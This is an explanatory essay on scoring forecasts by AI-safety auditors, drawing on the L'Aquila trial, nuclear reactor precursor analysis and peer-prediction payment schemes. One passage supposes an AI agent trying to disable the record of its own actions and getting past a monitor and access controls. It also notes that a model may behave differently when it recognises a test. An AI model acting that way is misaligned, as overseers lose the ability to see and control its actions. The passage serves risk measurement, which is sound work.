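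Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with negligent manslaughter and injury. According to the charge, which the judgment of the Tribunale di L'Aquila (2012) reproduces, they had assessed the risk in an "approximate, generic and ineffective" way and had given "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory" information that led people to stay indoors. They were not charged with failing to predict the earthquake. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the case covered 29 of the deaths. Residents had usually left their homes after a strong tremor. Two tremors struck in the hours before the earthquake, and prosecutors argued that the victims had stayed inside because De Bernardinis had reassured them.

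In October 2012 the court sentenced all seven defendants to six years in prison. Physics World reported that the judge, Marco Billi, gave his reasons in 943 pages and blamed the defendants for "conscious and uncritical" participation in a "media operation". In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter* reports that this sentence was suspended, and Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014) reports that the court acquitted him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13. Italy's supreme court upheld both outcomes in November 2015, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

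The courts had to decide for each victim whether the reassurance had caused that person to stay inside, and they didn't always agree. In 2024 a civil court rejected claims for damages over the deaths of students. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) reports that the court blamed the students' own "incautious" choice.

No one could tell from the earthquake alone whether the experts had assessed the risk badly. According to its minutes, the commission considered a strong earthquake in the near future improbable, though not impossible. If the chance was around 1 in 1,000, the estimate mentioned earlier, that description was fair even though an earthquake followed.

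De Bernardinis said scientists had told him the situation was favourable because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. Anyone could have checked that reasoning at the time. By the standard relation between magnitude and energy, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,000 times as much energy as the magnitude 4.1 tremor of 30 March, so a few hundred small tremors could not have released much of it. AI auditors also give reasons for their reassurances, and a reviewer can test those reasons even if the system never fails.

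The reassurance also combined two questions that Nichols would have kept separate. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low to justify evacuating a city, but it may well justify spending a night outdoors. If officials had given the public a probability, residents could have kept sleeping outdoors as a precaution even if evacuating the city wasn't justified.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Prosecutors charged the experts over the quality of their work, but would not have investigated it if a quiet month had followed the commission's reassurance. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the trial as an example of a general problem, which is that "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy" if people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe.

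A short calculation shows why. Recall that an auditor who believes the chance of failure is q but reports p has an expected Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. If a regulator scores the auditor only after failures, the second term disappears and leaves

q(1 − p)².

This is lowest when p = 1, whatever the auditor believes. The log score has the same problem, since q ln p is highest at p = 1. Scoring only the failures makes both rules improper, although they are proper when every case is scored.

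Looking at some of the clean years helps only partly. If the regulator scores every failure but only a fraction w of the years without one, the auditor's best report is

p = q / (q + w(1 − q)).

If the regulator reviews one clean year in ten, an auditor who believes the risk is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting about 9%. If it reviews one in a hundred, the best report is about 50%. If the regulator chooses the clean years at random, it can correct this by dividing each of their scores by w, the fraction of clean years it reviews. Each reviewed year then also counts for similar years that nobody reviewed, so the expected score is the same as if the regulator had scored every year.

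Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the dilemma in a simulation with 10,000 observations. One forecaster made the best possible predictions of a quantity whose standard deviation was 1. Another, the "extremist", added 2.5 to each prediction. Over all observations, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the highest 5% of observations, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

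They found a similar reversal in real forecasts of US economic growth and inflation between 1985 and 2011. The model that did best over the whole period did poorly when judged only on the most extreme tenth of quarters. On those quarters, all four models also seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster still ranked first even on extreme outcomes when the available information was good enough. So a board could reasonably blame an auditor for missing a failure that clear evidence had pointed to. But when even the best auditor would have given a failure a 1% chance, the auditors who predicted it will mostly be those who warn about everything.

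### What scores can't reveal about the worst cases

Auditors may also have to estimate how much harm a failure would do. The tail of such a forecast covers the largest losses. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) studied features that depend only on the far end of the tail, such as the largest possible loss or how quickly the probabilities shrink as losses grow.

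They proved that no scoring formula can make the truth the uniquely best answer to a question like "what is the largest possible loss?" Suppose losses can reach $1 billion in one scenario and $100 billion in another. If the second scenario has any chance of happening, the correct answer is $100 billion. A working formula would give "$1 billion" the better expected score when only the first scenario is possible, and "$100 billion" the better one when only the second is. As the probability of the second scenario rises from 0 to 1, the difference between the two expected scores changes linearly, so it must be zero at some probability in between. At that probability, the wrong answer, "$1 billion", scores as well as the right one, and at any lower probability above zero it scores better.

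Asking for the whole probability distribution doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster knows the true distribution but mixes in a one-in-a-million chance of losses far larger than any that could really occur. The forecast's largest possible loss is then far too high, but its expected log score is only about one millionth worse. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores has this weakness. For any difference in expected score, however small, some forecast with a badly exaggerated tail scores within that difference of the true distribution. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, showed that using several scoring rules together doesn't help.

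Under the theorem, a true forecast of extreme events still has the best expected score, but its lead over a false one can be too small to detect. The Brier and log scores still work well for the probability of one defined event, such as "this system will cause losses above $1 billion before the end of 2027". Brehmer and Strokorb note that some less extreme features of the tail are easier to score, including the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded. Boards should therefore ask auditors for the probability that harm will exceed each of several fixed levels, rather than for the worst possible outcome.

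### Scores and checks for extreme events

Some proper scores put extra weight on extreme outcomes without ignoring the others. One of them calculates a Brier score for the forecast probability that losses stay below each possible level, and gives more weight to the high levels. The weights depend only on the level, not on what happened, so an auditor who exaggerates the risk is still penalized in quiet years. When Lerch and colleagues applied such a score to their simulation, the extremist fell back to last place, with a penalty of 0.575 against 0.018 for the ideal forecaster.

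But weighting can't make up for missing data. A third forecaster, who ignored current information and always gave the long-run distribution, got 0.019, almost the same as the ideal forecaster. And if no observation reaches the heavily weighted region, whoever gave that region the lowest probability has the advantage. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues generated data with a high risk of extreme values and compared two imperfect forecasts. As they moved the weight further into the tail, the forecast that understated the risk more won the test more often. An auditor who reports zero risk would benefit in the same way.

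*Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) shows how easily forecasters can exploit a badly chosen test of single-number forecasts. A weather agency might want to know which of two systems is better at predicting heavy rain. If it counts only the hours in which at least 20 mm fell, forecasters can improve their scores by always predicting at least 20 mm. If it counts only the hours in which either system predicted at least 20 mm, forecasters can bring an hour into the test by raising their prediction to 20 mm when they expect to beat their rival. If only the first system's predictions decide which hours count, its makers can avoid the comparison altogether by never predicting more than 19.9 mm.

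Taggart's solution is to split the squared error into two parts, one for values below a threshold a and one for values above it, and to calculate both for every forecast. For a forecast x and an outcome y, the upper part is:

- 0 if both are below a;
- (y − x)² if both are at or above a;
- (y − a)² if only the outcome reaches a;
- (x − y)² − (a − y)² if only the forecast does.

With a threshold of 20 mm, predicting 25 mm when 5 mm falls gives a penalty of 400 − 225 = 175. False alarms therefore still carry a large penalty, and the forecaster does best by reporting the true expected value. An AI oversight board could apply the same formula to forecasts such as the number of people an incident will harm.

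A board can use scores to rank forecasters, but it may also want to know whether one auditor's probabilities for extreme events are reliable. Allen and colleagues propose two checks, which they together call tail calibration. The first compares how often outcomes exceed a high threshold with how often the forecasts implied they would. If an auditor gives each of 300 independent systems a 1% chance of a major incident and nine have one, incidents are three times as common as forecast. The second tests whether the sizes of the outcomes above the threshold match the forecasts.

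A forecaster can pass either check and fail the other. One who gives every large loss a tenth of its true probability can still describe the relative sizes of large losses correctly. Another can be right about how often large losses occur on average but expect them in the wrong cases, and so underestimate them when they happen. The second check should be used with the first because it considers only extreme outcomes, as a court does after a disaster.

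Allen and colleagues tested their checks on European rainfall forecasts, where data are plentiful. With three AI incidents, an evaluator would learn almost nothing from the second check. Lowering the threshold to include smaller incidents would provide more data, but a forecaster who is reliable about small incidents may not be reliable about large ones.

### Liability for false reassurance

A law that made auditors liable when they declare a system safe and it then fails would in effect score them only on failures. Under the earlier contract, which has a stake of $1 million and charges an auditor according to the Brier score, an honest auditor who reports a 1% chance of failure pays $100 in each year without a failure and $980,100 in a year with one. If the contract drops the small charge for years without a failure, the auditor's best report jumps from 1% to 100%.

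If the auditor must give a verdict of safe or unsafe, that verdict will depend on what a warning costs the auditor. If warnings are free, the auditor should never call anything safe. But companies may stop hiring an auditor who keeps raising alarms. Suppose a warning costs the auditor a $5 million contract, and a false reassurance costs $50 million in damages. The auditor will warn only if the chance of failure is above 10%. But if a delay would cost the company $100 million and prevent a $10 billion disaster, the auditor should warn whenever that chance is above 1%. The same liability rule can therefore produce too many warnings or too few.

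Fining auditors for false alarms could in theory discourage excessive warnings, but if the company heeds a warning, nobody learns whether it was false. Liability also encourages vague language. An auditor who writes that failure is "unlikely but cannot be excluded" has a defence whatever happens, and nobody can score the statement.

A better rule would make auditors liable for careless work, whatever the outcome. Before release, they would have to state a probability of failure and their reasons. A reviewer would check whether they had run the tests they described and disclosed their doubts. To reduce hindsight bias, the regulator could give reviewers both audits that preceded failures and randomly chosen audits that didn't, without telling them which were which. A famous failure would be hard to disguise, but careless auditors could then face the same penalty whether or not a failure followed.

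## Nuclear reactor risk estimates: checking small probabilities against near misses

Nuclear engineers have very few past cases to learn from when they estimate the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. Since the 1970s they have calculated it from how often pumps, valves, power supplies and people fail. They lay out each step so that reviewers can challenge the reasoning before an accident happens, and they also use near misses as evidence.

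### How the Reactor Safety Study reached 1 in 20,000

The first full estimate of reactor risk was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it for the Atomic Energy Commission, and the commission's successor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it. US plants had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record excluded only core-melt rates above about 1 in 70 per reactor-year.

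Earlier calculations disagreed wildly. One estimate from the 1960s put the chance of a major accident at no more than one in 500 reactor-years, while another put it between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces back through the smaller failures that could cause it, until it reaches parts with known failure rates. The probabilities roughly add where any one of several failures is enough (an OR gate) and, if the failures are independent, multiply where all of them must happen (an AND gate).

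In this example, a plant's safety systems need both alternating and direct current. Alternating current fails only if the grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail. If the grid fails with probability 0.02 and the diesels with probability 0.05, alternating current fails with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. If direct current also fails with probability 0.001, the chance of losing either one is about 0.002. The layout and the final sum come from the study, and the other figures are illustrative.

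That result feeds an event tree for a large pipe break. Suppose that emergency cooling, when it has power, fails with probability 0.008.

| After a large pipe break | Probability | Does the core melt? |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling both work | 0.998 × 0.992 = 0.990 | No |
| Power works, cooling fails | 0.998 × 0.008 = 0.008 | Yes |
| Power fails, so cooling can't run | 0.002 | Yes |

The core therefore melts after about 1% of large breaks. If such a break happens once in 1,000 reactor-years, this path adds 1 in 100,000 to each reactor's yearly risk of a core melt. Five paths of that size would add up to 1 in 20,000, the study's total for all core melts. With 100 reactors running, that total implied a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

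The real trees had thousands of paths. The team modelled two plants in detail and treated them as typical of the rest. Reactors had too little operating history to supply most of the failure rates, so the team borrowed data from chemical plants and fossil-fuel power stations. For most parts, the highest plausible failure rate was 10 or 100 times the lowest. The team drew random values from these ranges to see how the errors combined, and judged its accident probabilities to be uncertain by a factor of five in either direction.

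### The Lewis committee and Three Mile Island

In 1977 the NRC asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, but were certain that its error range was too narrow. They blamed sparse data, poor statistics and an inability to quantify failures that share a cause. They were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study concluded.

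Other errors made the estimate too high. Operators can improvise in an emergency, as they did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, but the team could not quantify this. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with the interviewer that the findings might be right but impossible to check.

The committee nevertheless endorsed the method and urged the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could give high confidence in a core-melt probability well below "the limit set by experience". The nuclear industry's analysts thought the figures were too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, but conceded that its error range was too small by a factor of 13.

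In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. According to WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, the Commission also said it did not consider the estimate of overall accident risk reliable.

Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed much of the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Wellock writes that the accident restored the study's credibility. It did so because the team had identified the right kind of accident, whether or not 1 in 20,000 was the right number. Identifying it would not have improved the team's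 Brier score, though a regulator could have acted on the finding years earlier.

### Comparing the estimate with the worldwide record

Power reactors worldwide have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implies about one so far. Severe core melts have destroyed five power reactors: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Whether these melts contradict the estimate depends on what one counts. In the table below, reactor-years are rounded, and the last column gives the probability of at least that many melts if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 and melts were independent.

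| What is counted | Reactor-years | Melts | One per | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US water-cooled reactors | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 22% |
| Light-water reactors worldwide, Fukushima as one accident | 16,000 | 2 | 8,000 | 19% |
| Light-water reactors worldwide, Fukushima as three | 16,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 0.9% |
| All power reactors, Fukushima as one accident | 20,000 | 3 | 6,700 | 8% |
| All power reactors, Fukushima as three | 20,000 | 5 | 4,000 | 0.4% |

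Some fuel also melted at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. A looser definition that includes those three raises the count again, to at least eight melts, or one per 2,500 reactor-years.

People who think the record refutes the estimate can point to the bottom row. They can also object that defenders could excuse any accident afterwards by calling the reactor untypical. Defenders reply that the study covered only the water-cooled reactors then in use in the United States, and that the NRC had warned against applying its figure to later reactors. Rasmussen's team set those limits before it knew which reactors would fail, so they are a fair reason to leave out Chernobyl, Fermi 1 and Saint-Laurent. They are a weaker reason to leave out Fukushima, whose boiling-water reactors came from an American design much like one the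 team had analysed, although few American plants face a comparable tsunami.

Half a century of American experience is consistent with the study's estimate of 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years for the plants it covered, but the test is weak. One melt in 5,000 reactor-years is only about 1.8 times as likely if the true rate is 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's error range, as it is if the rate is 1 in 20,000. The record does count against the industry's correction. Dividing the core-melt estimate by 12 gives 1 in 240,000, and at that rate the chance of even one American core melt by now would have been about 2%.

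The observed accident rate also depends on when it is calculated. US plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years when Three Mile Island failed, so a critic that spring could have claimed a rate of one accident per 400 reactor-years. Counting the same accident over all US operation to date gives one per 5,000. Ending the count at a disaster exaggerates the risk for much the same reason that judging forecasters only after a disaster does. The later figure is an imperfect test too, because the accident led plants to change their equipment and training.

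### Turning near misses into probabilities

Lewis and colleagues had recommended that the NRC analyse precursors with the study's methods. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. Regulations require plants to report certain events, and a national laboratory screens 100 to 200 of these reports a year, discarding about 85%. For the most serious of the rest, an analyst adjusts a computer model of the plant, built from event trees and fault trees, to match what happened. Anything that failed during the event gets a failure probability of 1. Most systems that worked keep their usual probability of failing, because they might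 not work next time. The model then calculates the probability that the event would have ended in core damage.

Suppose the pipe in the earlier example really breaks and every safety system works. The analyst changes the probability of a break from 1 in 1,000 to 1, which makes the conditional probability of a core melt about 0.01.

Often nothing has set off an accident, but staff discover that equipment was broken. The analyst then calculates how much this raised the risk while it lasted. If the diesels in the example were dead for a month, the probability of losing alternating current rose from 0.001 to 0.02, and the chance of a melt after a pipe break rose from about 0.010 to 0.029. The chance of a pipe break in any one month is 0.001/12, so the added risk is

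(0.029 − 0.010) × 0.001/12 ≈ 1.6 in a million.

That would barely qualify as a precursor. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* defines a precursor as an event with at least a 1 in a million probability of leading to core damage, with a higher threshold for some reactor shutdowns. The probability is at least 1 in 10,000 for an "important" precursor and at least 1 in 1,000 for a "significant" one, so the pipe break would be significant.

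Of the events on the NRC's list that didn't end in core damage, the Browns Ferry fire has the highest figure, 0.4. An engineer started it while using a candle to check for air leaks. The NRC gives 0.3 to a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California, and 0.001 to a relief valve that stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, 18 months before the same kind of failure at Three Mile Island.

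The list has 28 significant precursors from 1973 until Three Mile Island. Their probabilities sum to about 0.9, which, if they are right, is the expected number of core melts from such events at American plants. Spread over roughly 400 reactor-years, that is about 1 per 440 reactor-years, more than 40 times the study's estimate. This rate can be calculated without any core melt having occurred. Nobody had this sum at the time, because the program did not yet exist.

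However, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco account for 0.7 of the 0.9 total, and the 0.4 for Browns Ferry may be far too high if operators are as good at improvising as the Lewis committee suspected. Without those two events, the rate falls to about 1 in 1,900, which is still ten times the study's figure.

Precursors are also common enough to count. One NRC report lists 149 in a decade, or roughly 1,000 reactor-years across about 100 plants, with no significant ones since 2002. That is enough to estimate their rate to within about 16%, whereas a decade without core melts shows only that the melt rate is probably below 1 per 330 reactor-years. Scoring forecasts of precursors could therefore distinguish good forecasters from bad ones within a few years.

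The list can also draw attention to a particular plant, such as Davis-Besse, which appears on it seven times between 1977 and 2002. But the program's main purpose has been to measure risk across all plants, and most plants have too few serious precursors to compare.

### Shared causes and gaps in the model

The precursor method assumes that a real accident would follow a path already in the model, and that the remaining safeguards would fail about as often as the model predicts. A failure that disables several safeguards at once can violate both assumptions.

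At Fukushima an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of the diesel generators, batteries and switchgear. If the grid, the diesels and direct current fail independently, the earlier figures give a probability of 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in a million, of losing all three together. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood disables all three, the true probability is about a thousand times higher. Monthly tests of the diesels would not have revealed this risk, because diesels that start reliably on dry days may all fail in the same flood.

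Rasmussen's team knew about the problem and spent much of its effort looking for shared causes, such as one technician making the same mistake on several valves. But analysts can include only causes they think of and have data for. The NRC didn't finish adding earthquakes to its plant models until December 2017, and in 2024 most models still left out fires and floods inside the plant, even though the worst precursor on the NRC's list was a fire. Analysts now assess those hazards separately, often without calculating a probability.

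This also limits how well precursors can check the original estimate. If the same missing hazard makes both the estimate and the conditional probabilities too low, they will agree even though both are wrong.

### Scoring a forecast of when a failure will come

Forecasters may predict when a system will fail instead of how likely it is to fail in a given year. Most of the systems will not have failed by the time the forecasts are scored. Statisticians call such waiting times right-censored, because all anyone knows is that any failure will come after the cutoff.

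Scoring only the forecasts for systems that have failed would favour pessimists, just as judging forecasters only after disasters does. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) instead scores every forecast, but only up to the cutoff τ.

Let F(s) be the forecast probability that the system fails by time s, and let x(s) be 1 if it has failed by then and 0 if not. The penalty is

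∫₀^τ (F(s) − x(s))² ds,

which is the Brier score for "has it failed yet?", added up over every moment until the cutoff. In a simulation of 10,000 products, a forecaster who expected failures too early beat one who used the same information correctly when only the products that had failed within four months counted. With this formula and a six-month cutoff, the better forecaster won, with a penalty of 0.232 against the pessimist's 0.275.

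If a system is still running at the cutoff, the log version gives a penalty of −ln(1 − F(τ)). If auditors A and B expect constant failure rates of 0.001 and 0.01 a year, ten years without a failure give A a penalty of 0.01 and B a penalty of 0.10. If the system fails before the cutoff, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability density the auditor gave to the time of failure. For a failure after four years, A's penalty is 6.91 and B's is 4.65. Scoring waiting times lets a board use the evidence it has so far without favouring pessimists, though it adds no evidence that yearly forecasts lacked.

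The board also has to avoid asking for an average waiting time if scoring stops at a fixed cutoff. Taggart and colleagues proved that no scoring formula can reliably reward the true average in that case. If scoring stops after five years, for example, two forecasts can agree completely about those years but give different averages because they differ about later years. Nothing that happens before the cutoff can show which average is right.

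A board can instead ask for the date by which the chance of failure reaches 1%. Auditor A would answer about ten years from now and B about one. The simplest scoring formula for this question sets the penalty at 1% of the gap in years if the answer is earlier than the failure, and 99% of the gap if it is later. The formula treats any time beyond the cutoff as the cutoff itself. With a five-year cutoff and no failure, A's penalty is zero and B's is 0.04. If the system fails after three years, A's penalty is 1.98 and B's is 0.02.

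All of this requires a cutoff fixed in advance, and the paper does not cover systems that are withdrawn at unpredictable times. AI companies often retire models early. If they tend to withdraw the ones that look dangerous, the remaining models will seem safer than the whole group was, and optimistic auditors will score better than they should. Choosing a cutoff shorter than most models' lifetimes would help.

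### What an AI precursor program would need

The first requirement is mandatory incident reporting. American nuclear plants have to report incidents, whereas the scheme OpenAI proposed in September 2026 is voluntary. Even with mandatory reporting, a company that monitors its systems closely will find more incidents than one that barely looks, so a regulator that ranked companies by the number of reports would penalize companies for monitoring well. The regulator would need to inspect how each company searches for incidents as well as what it finds.

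Analysts would also have to agree on which failure they are trying to prevent and which steps lead to it. Engineers can define core damage as a physical condition, but AI has no single equivalent, so even the 2026 attack on Hugging Face would be hard to place on a scale like the NRC's. A program could begin with a few separate trees, perhaps one for sabotage by an AI system and another for help with a biological attack.

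Suppose an AI agent tries to switch off the record of its own actions, and a monitoring program stops it. If the monitor misses one such attempt in ten, and access controls fail to stop one in 50 of those it misses, the conditional probability of success is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. That would be a significant precursor on the NRC's scale. But an agent that can deceive the monitor may also know how to get around the access controls. If the access controls fail to stop half of the attempts the monitor misses, the probability is 0.05, or 25 times higher. In that case, an analyst who multiplied the two average failure rates would underestimate the risk.

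Someone outside the company must be able to check such numbers. This is easier than for reactors in one respect, because testers can repeat an attempted sabotage a thousand times in a copy of the system and count how often the monitor misses it. They should also measure how often the access controls fail when the monitor misses the sabotage. These tests are less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and they go out of date when the company changes the model or the monitor.

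The NRC has a second analyst review every potential precursor, gives the plant 30 days to comment on those that pass the threshold, and publishes the detailed analyses. When the Commission moved the program to its research office in 1998, it said this work must remain independent of licensing. An AI program that scores auditors on their forecasts of next year's precursors would need a similar separation, with someone other than the auditors deciding which incidents count. Otherwise, an auditor who had forecast a quiet year could improve their score by classifying a serious incident as minor.

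## Peer prediction: paying auditors by comparing their reports

A board can score more events if it includes precursors, but someone still has to establish what happened. Peer prediction scores auditors without ground truth. Two auditors examine the same system separately, and each one's pay depends on how their report relates to the other's. Reciprocal scoring applies the same idea to probabilities by paying forecasters for predicting another group's median forecast.

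The obvious version of peer prediction pays auditors for agreeing, and it fails when flaws are rare. Suppose 2% of AI systems have a certain serious flaw, and every auditor has a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 5%. An auditor who finds signs of the flaw should expect a second auditor to report it only about 21% of the time, so an auditor paid for agreement would not report the flaw.

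### Scoring the forecast that a report implies

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed a better way to pay online product reviewers. An organiser uses each reviewer's report to update a forecast of what another reviewer, the peer, will report. When the peer's report arrives, the organiser scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule and pays the first reviewer the resulting score.

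In their example, half of all products are good and half are bad. Good products satisfy 85% of buyers and bad ones satisfy 45%. A dissatisfied buyer should still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied, so a buyer paid for agreeing with the next one would claim to be satisfied. Under the log score, an honest complaint leads the organiser to forecast a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied, and the complaining buyer's expected score is about −0.69. A false claim of satisfaction raises the forecast to 71%, which the buyer knows is too high, and lowers the expected score to about −0.75.

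Reviewers have an incentive to report honestly because an honest report leads the organiser to the same forecast that the reviewer would have made, and under a proper scoring rule no other forecast has a better expected score. Reviewers only have to say what they saw, without calculating anything.

This works only if the peer is honest too. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy, but there may be other equilibria. The two reviewers must not collude, and their experiences must be related, so that one is evidence about the other. Everyone, including the organiser, must also start from the same prior, which is their estimate of how common good products are and how often good and bad products satisfy buyers.

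AI auditors are unlikely to share a prior. Suppose the board assumes that 2% of systems are flawed, but an auditor believes the figure is 0.2%, the same tenfold difference as between auditors A and B. After finding signs of a flaw, this auditor thinks there is a 7% chance that a peer will report it. The board would forecast 21% if the auditor reported the flaw and 5% if not, and 5% is closer to the auditor's 7%. The auditor therefore expects a score of −0.33 for reporting the finding and a better score, −0.26, for hiding it. Miller and colleagues suggest letting people state their priors as well, preferably before they examine the product. The board would then have to calculate a separate forecast for every auditor.

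They also suggest raising the stakes until they outweigh any outside reason to lie. If the auditor does share the board's 2% prior, reporting a finding is worth about 0.15 points of log score more than hiding it. Each point would then have to pay more than $33 million to outweigh the loss of a $5 million contract. Even that works only if auditors trust their peers to resist the same temptation.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a scoring method that does not require the scorer to know the prior, although respondents must still share one. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Suppose many auditors examine a flawed system and 75% of them report the flaw, but the geometric mean of all the auditors' predictions was about 15%. Reporting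 the flaw then scores ln(0.75/0.15), or about 1.6. Auditors who find a flaw can therefore expect to gain by reporting it, even if they think most of their colleagues will disagree.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that Prelec's guarantee requires the number of respondents to grow without limit, and OpenAI has only four assessors. A later version of Prelec's method works for small groups, but it pays the most when everyone blindly gives the same answer.

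### Why silence pays when flaws are rare

Miller and colleagues' payment has a similar weakness, and rare flaws make it severe. Call a report that a system is flawed a flag. In the example with a 2% flaw rate, an honest auditor flags

0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.4%

of systems. Only 0.015/0.064, or 23%, of the flagged systems are really flawed. If one auditor flags a system, the chance that the peer flags it too is therefore 0.234 × 0.75 + 0.766 × 0.05, or 0.214. If the first auditor doesn't flag it, the chance is 0.054.

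When everyone is honest, the expected log score per audit is

0.064 × (0.214 ln 0.214 + 0.786 ln 0.786) + 0.936 × (0.054 ln 0.054 + 0.946 ln 0.946) ≈ −0.229.

Now suppose no auditor ever flags anything. The board gives "no flag" a probability of 0.946 every time, and that is always the outcome, so each auditor scores ln 0.946, or −0.055. An auditor who flagged something would lead the board to forecast 0.786 for "no flag" and would score −0.241. Never flagging is therefore also an equilibrium, and it scores better than honest reporting. The same is true under the Brier score, where the average penalty is 0.003 for never flagging and 0.058 for honest reporting.

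Auditors who stay silent also avoid the work. Suppose an audit costs $100,000. If the peers are honest, an auditor who does nothing and never flags expects a score only 0.0096 lower than one who does the work. The board must therefore pay at least $10.4 million per point to make the work worthwhile. At that rate, auditors who all stay silent earn about $1.8 million more per audit than auditors who are all honest, and they also save the $100,000. Raising the payment per point would increase their gain from staying silent.

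Miller and colleagues propose funding each reviewer's reward from the other reviewers' payments, so that the group as a whole can't make money by colluding. This is only a partial defence, because auditors would break even on average whether they were all honest or all silent, and silence would still save them $100,000 per audit.

They also propose choosing each reviewer's peer at random after the reports are in, and bringing in an outside expert when the ratings look suspicious. Choosing the peer late makes it harder for two auditors to collude, but auditors who never flag anything don't need to know who their peers are. Their silence also doesn't look very suspicious, because an honest auditor has about a 27% chance of going 20 audits without a flag.

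### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh removed the extra reward for silence by comparing reports across several systems. In the simplest version of their method, an auditor gains 1 if their report matches the peer's on a system they both examined, and loses 1 if their report on a second system matches the peer's report on a third. The deduction estimates how often the two would agree by chance.

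If nobody ever flags anything, the reports always match in both comparisons, so the reward is zero. Honest auditors agree on the same system 89.94% of the time. Their reports on different systems match 0.064² + 0.936², or 88.02%, of the time. The difference is 0.0192, which is also

2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × (0.75 − 0.05)².

| What every auditor does | Miller and colleagues' payment (log score) | Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment |
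|---|---|---|
| Works and reports honestly | −0.229 | 0.019 |
| Never flags | −0.055 | 0 |
| Flags 6.4% of systems at random | −0.244 | 0 |
| Always flags | −1.541 | 0 |

Flagging a system pays for an auditor who finds signs of a flaw, even though the auditor still expects the peer to disagree. Flagging lowers the chance of a match from 79% to 21%, a loss of 0.57. But the same report also counts towards the deduction for another system, where a flag lowers the chance of a match from 94% to 6% and saves 0.87, for a net gain of 0.30. An auditor who found nothing would lose 0.89 by flagging the system and save only 0.87, so it is better not to.

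Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that, under this payment, auditors earn the most in the equilibrium where they all make an effort and report honestly, as long as they have no reason to treat some systems differently before examining them. The board doesn't need to know how common flaws are.

However, the reward for honesty is small and erratic. To cover a $100,000 audit, each point must be worth $5.2 million. In the simplest version, an honest auditor would then win $5.2 million in about 11% of audits, lose the same amount in about 9%, and get nothing in the rest. Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge that the expected reward shrinks towards zero as one answer becomes almost certain. If 0.1% of systems were flawed instead of 2%, each point would need to be worth about $102 million.

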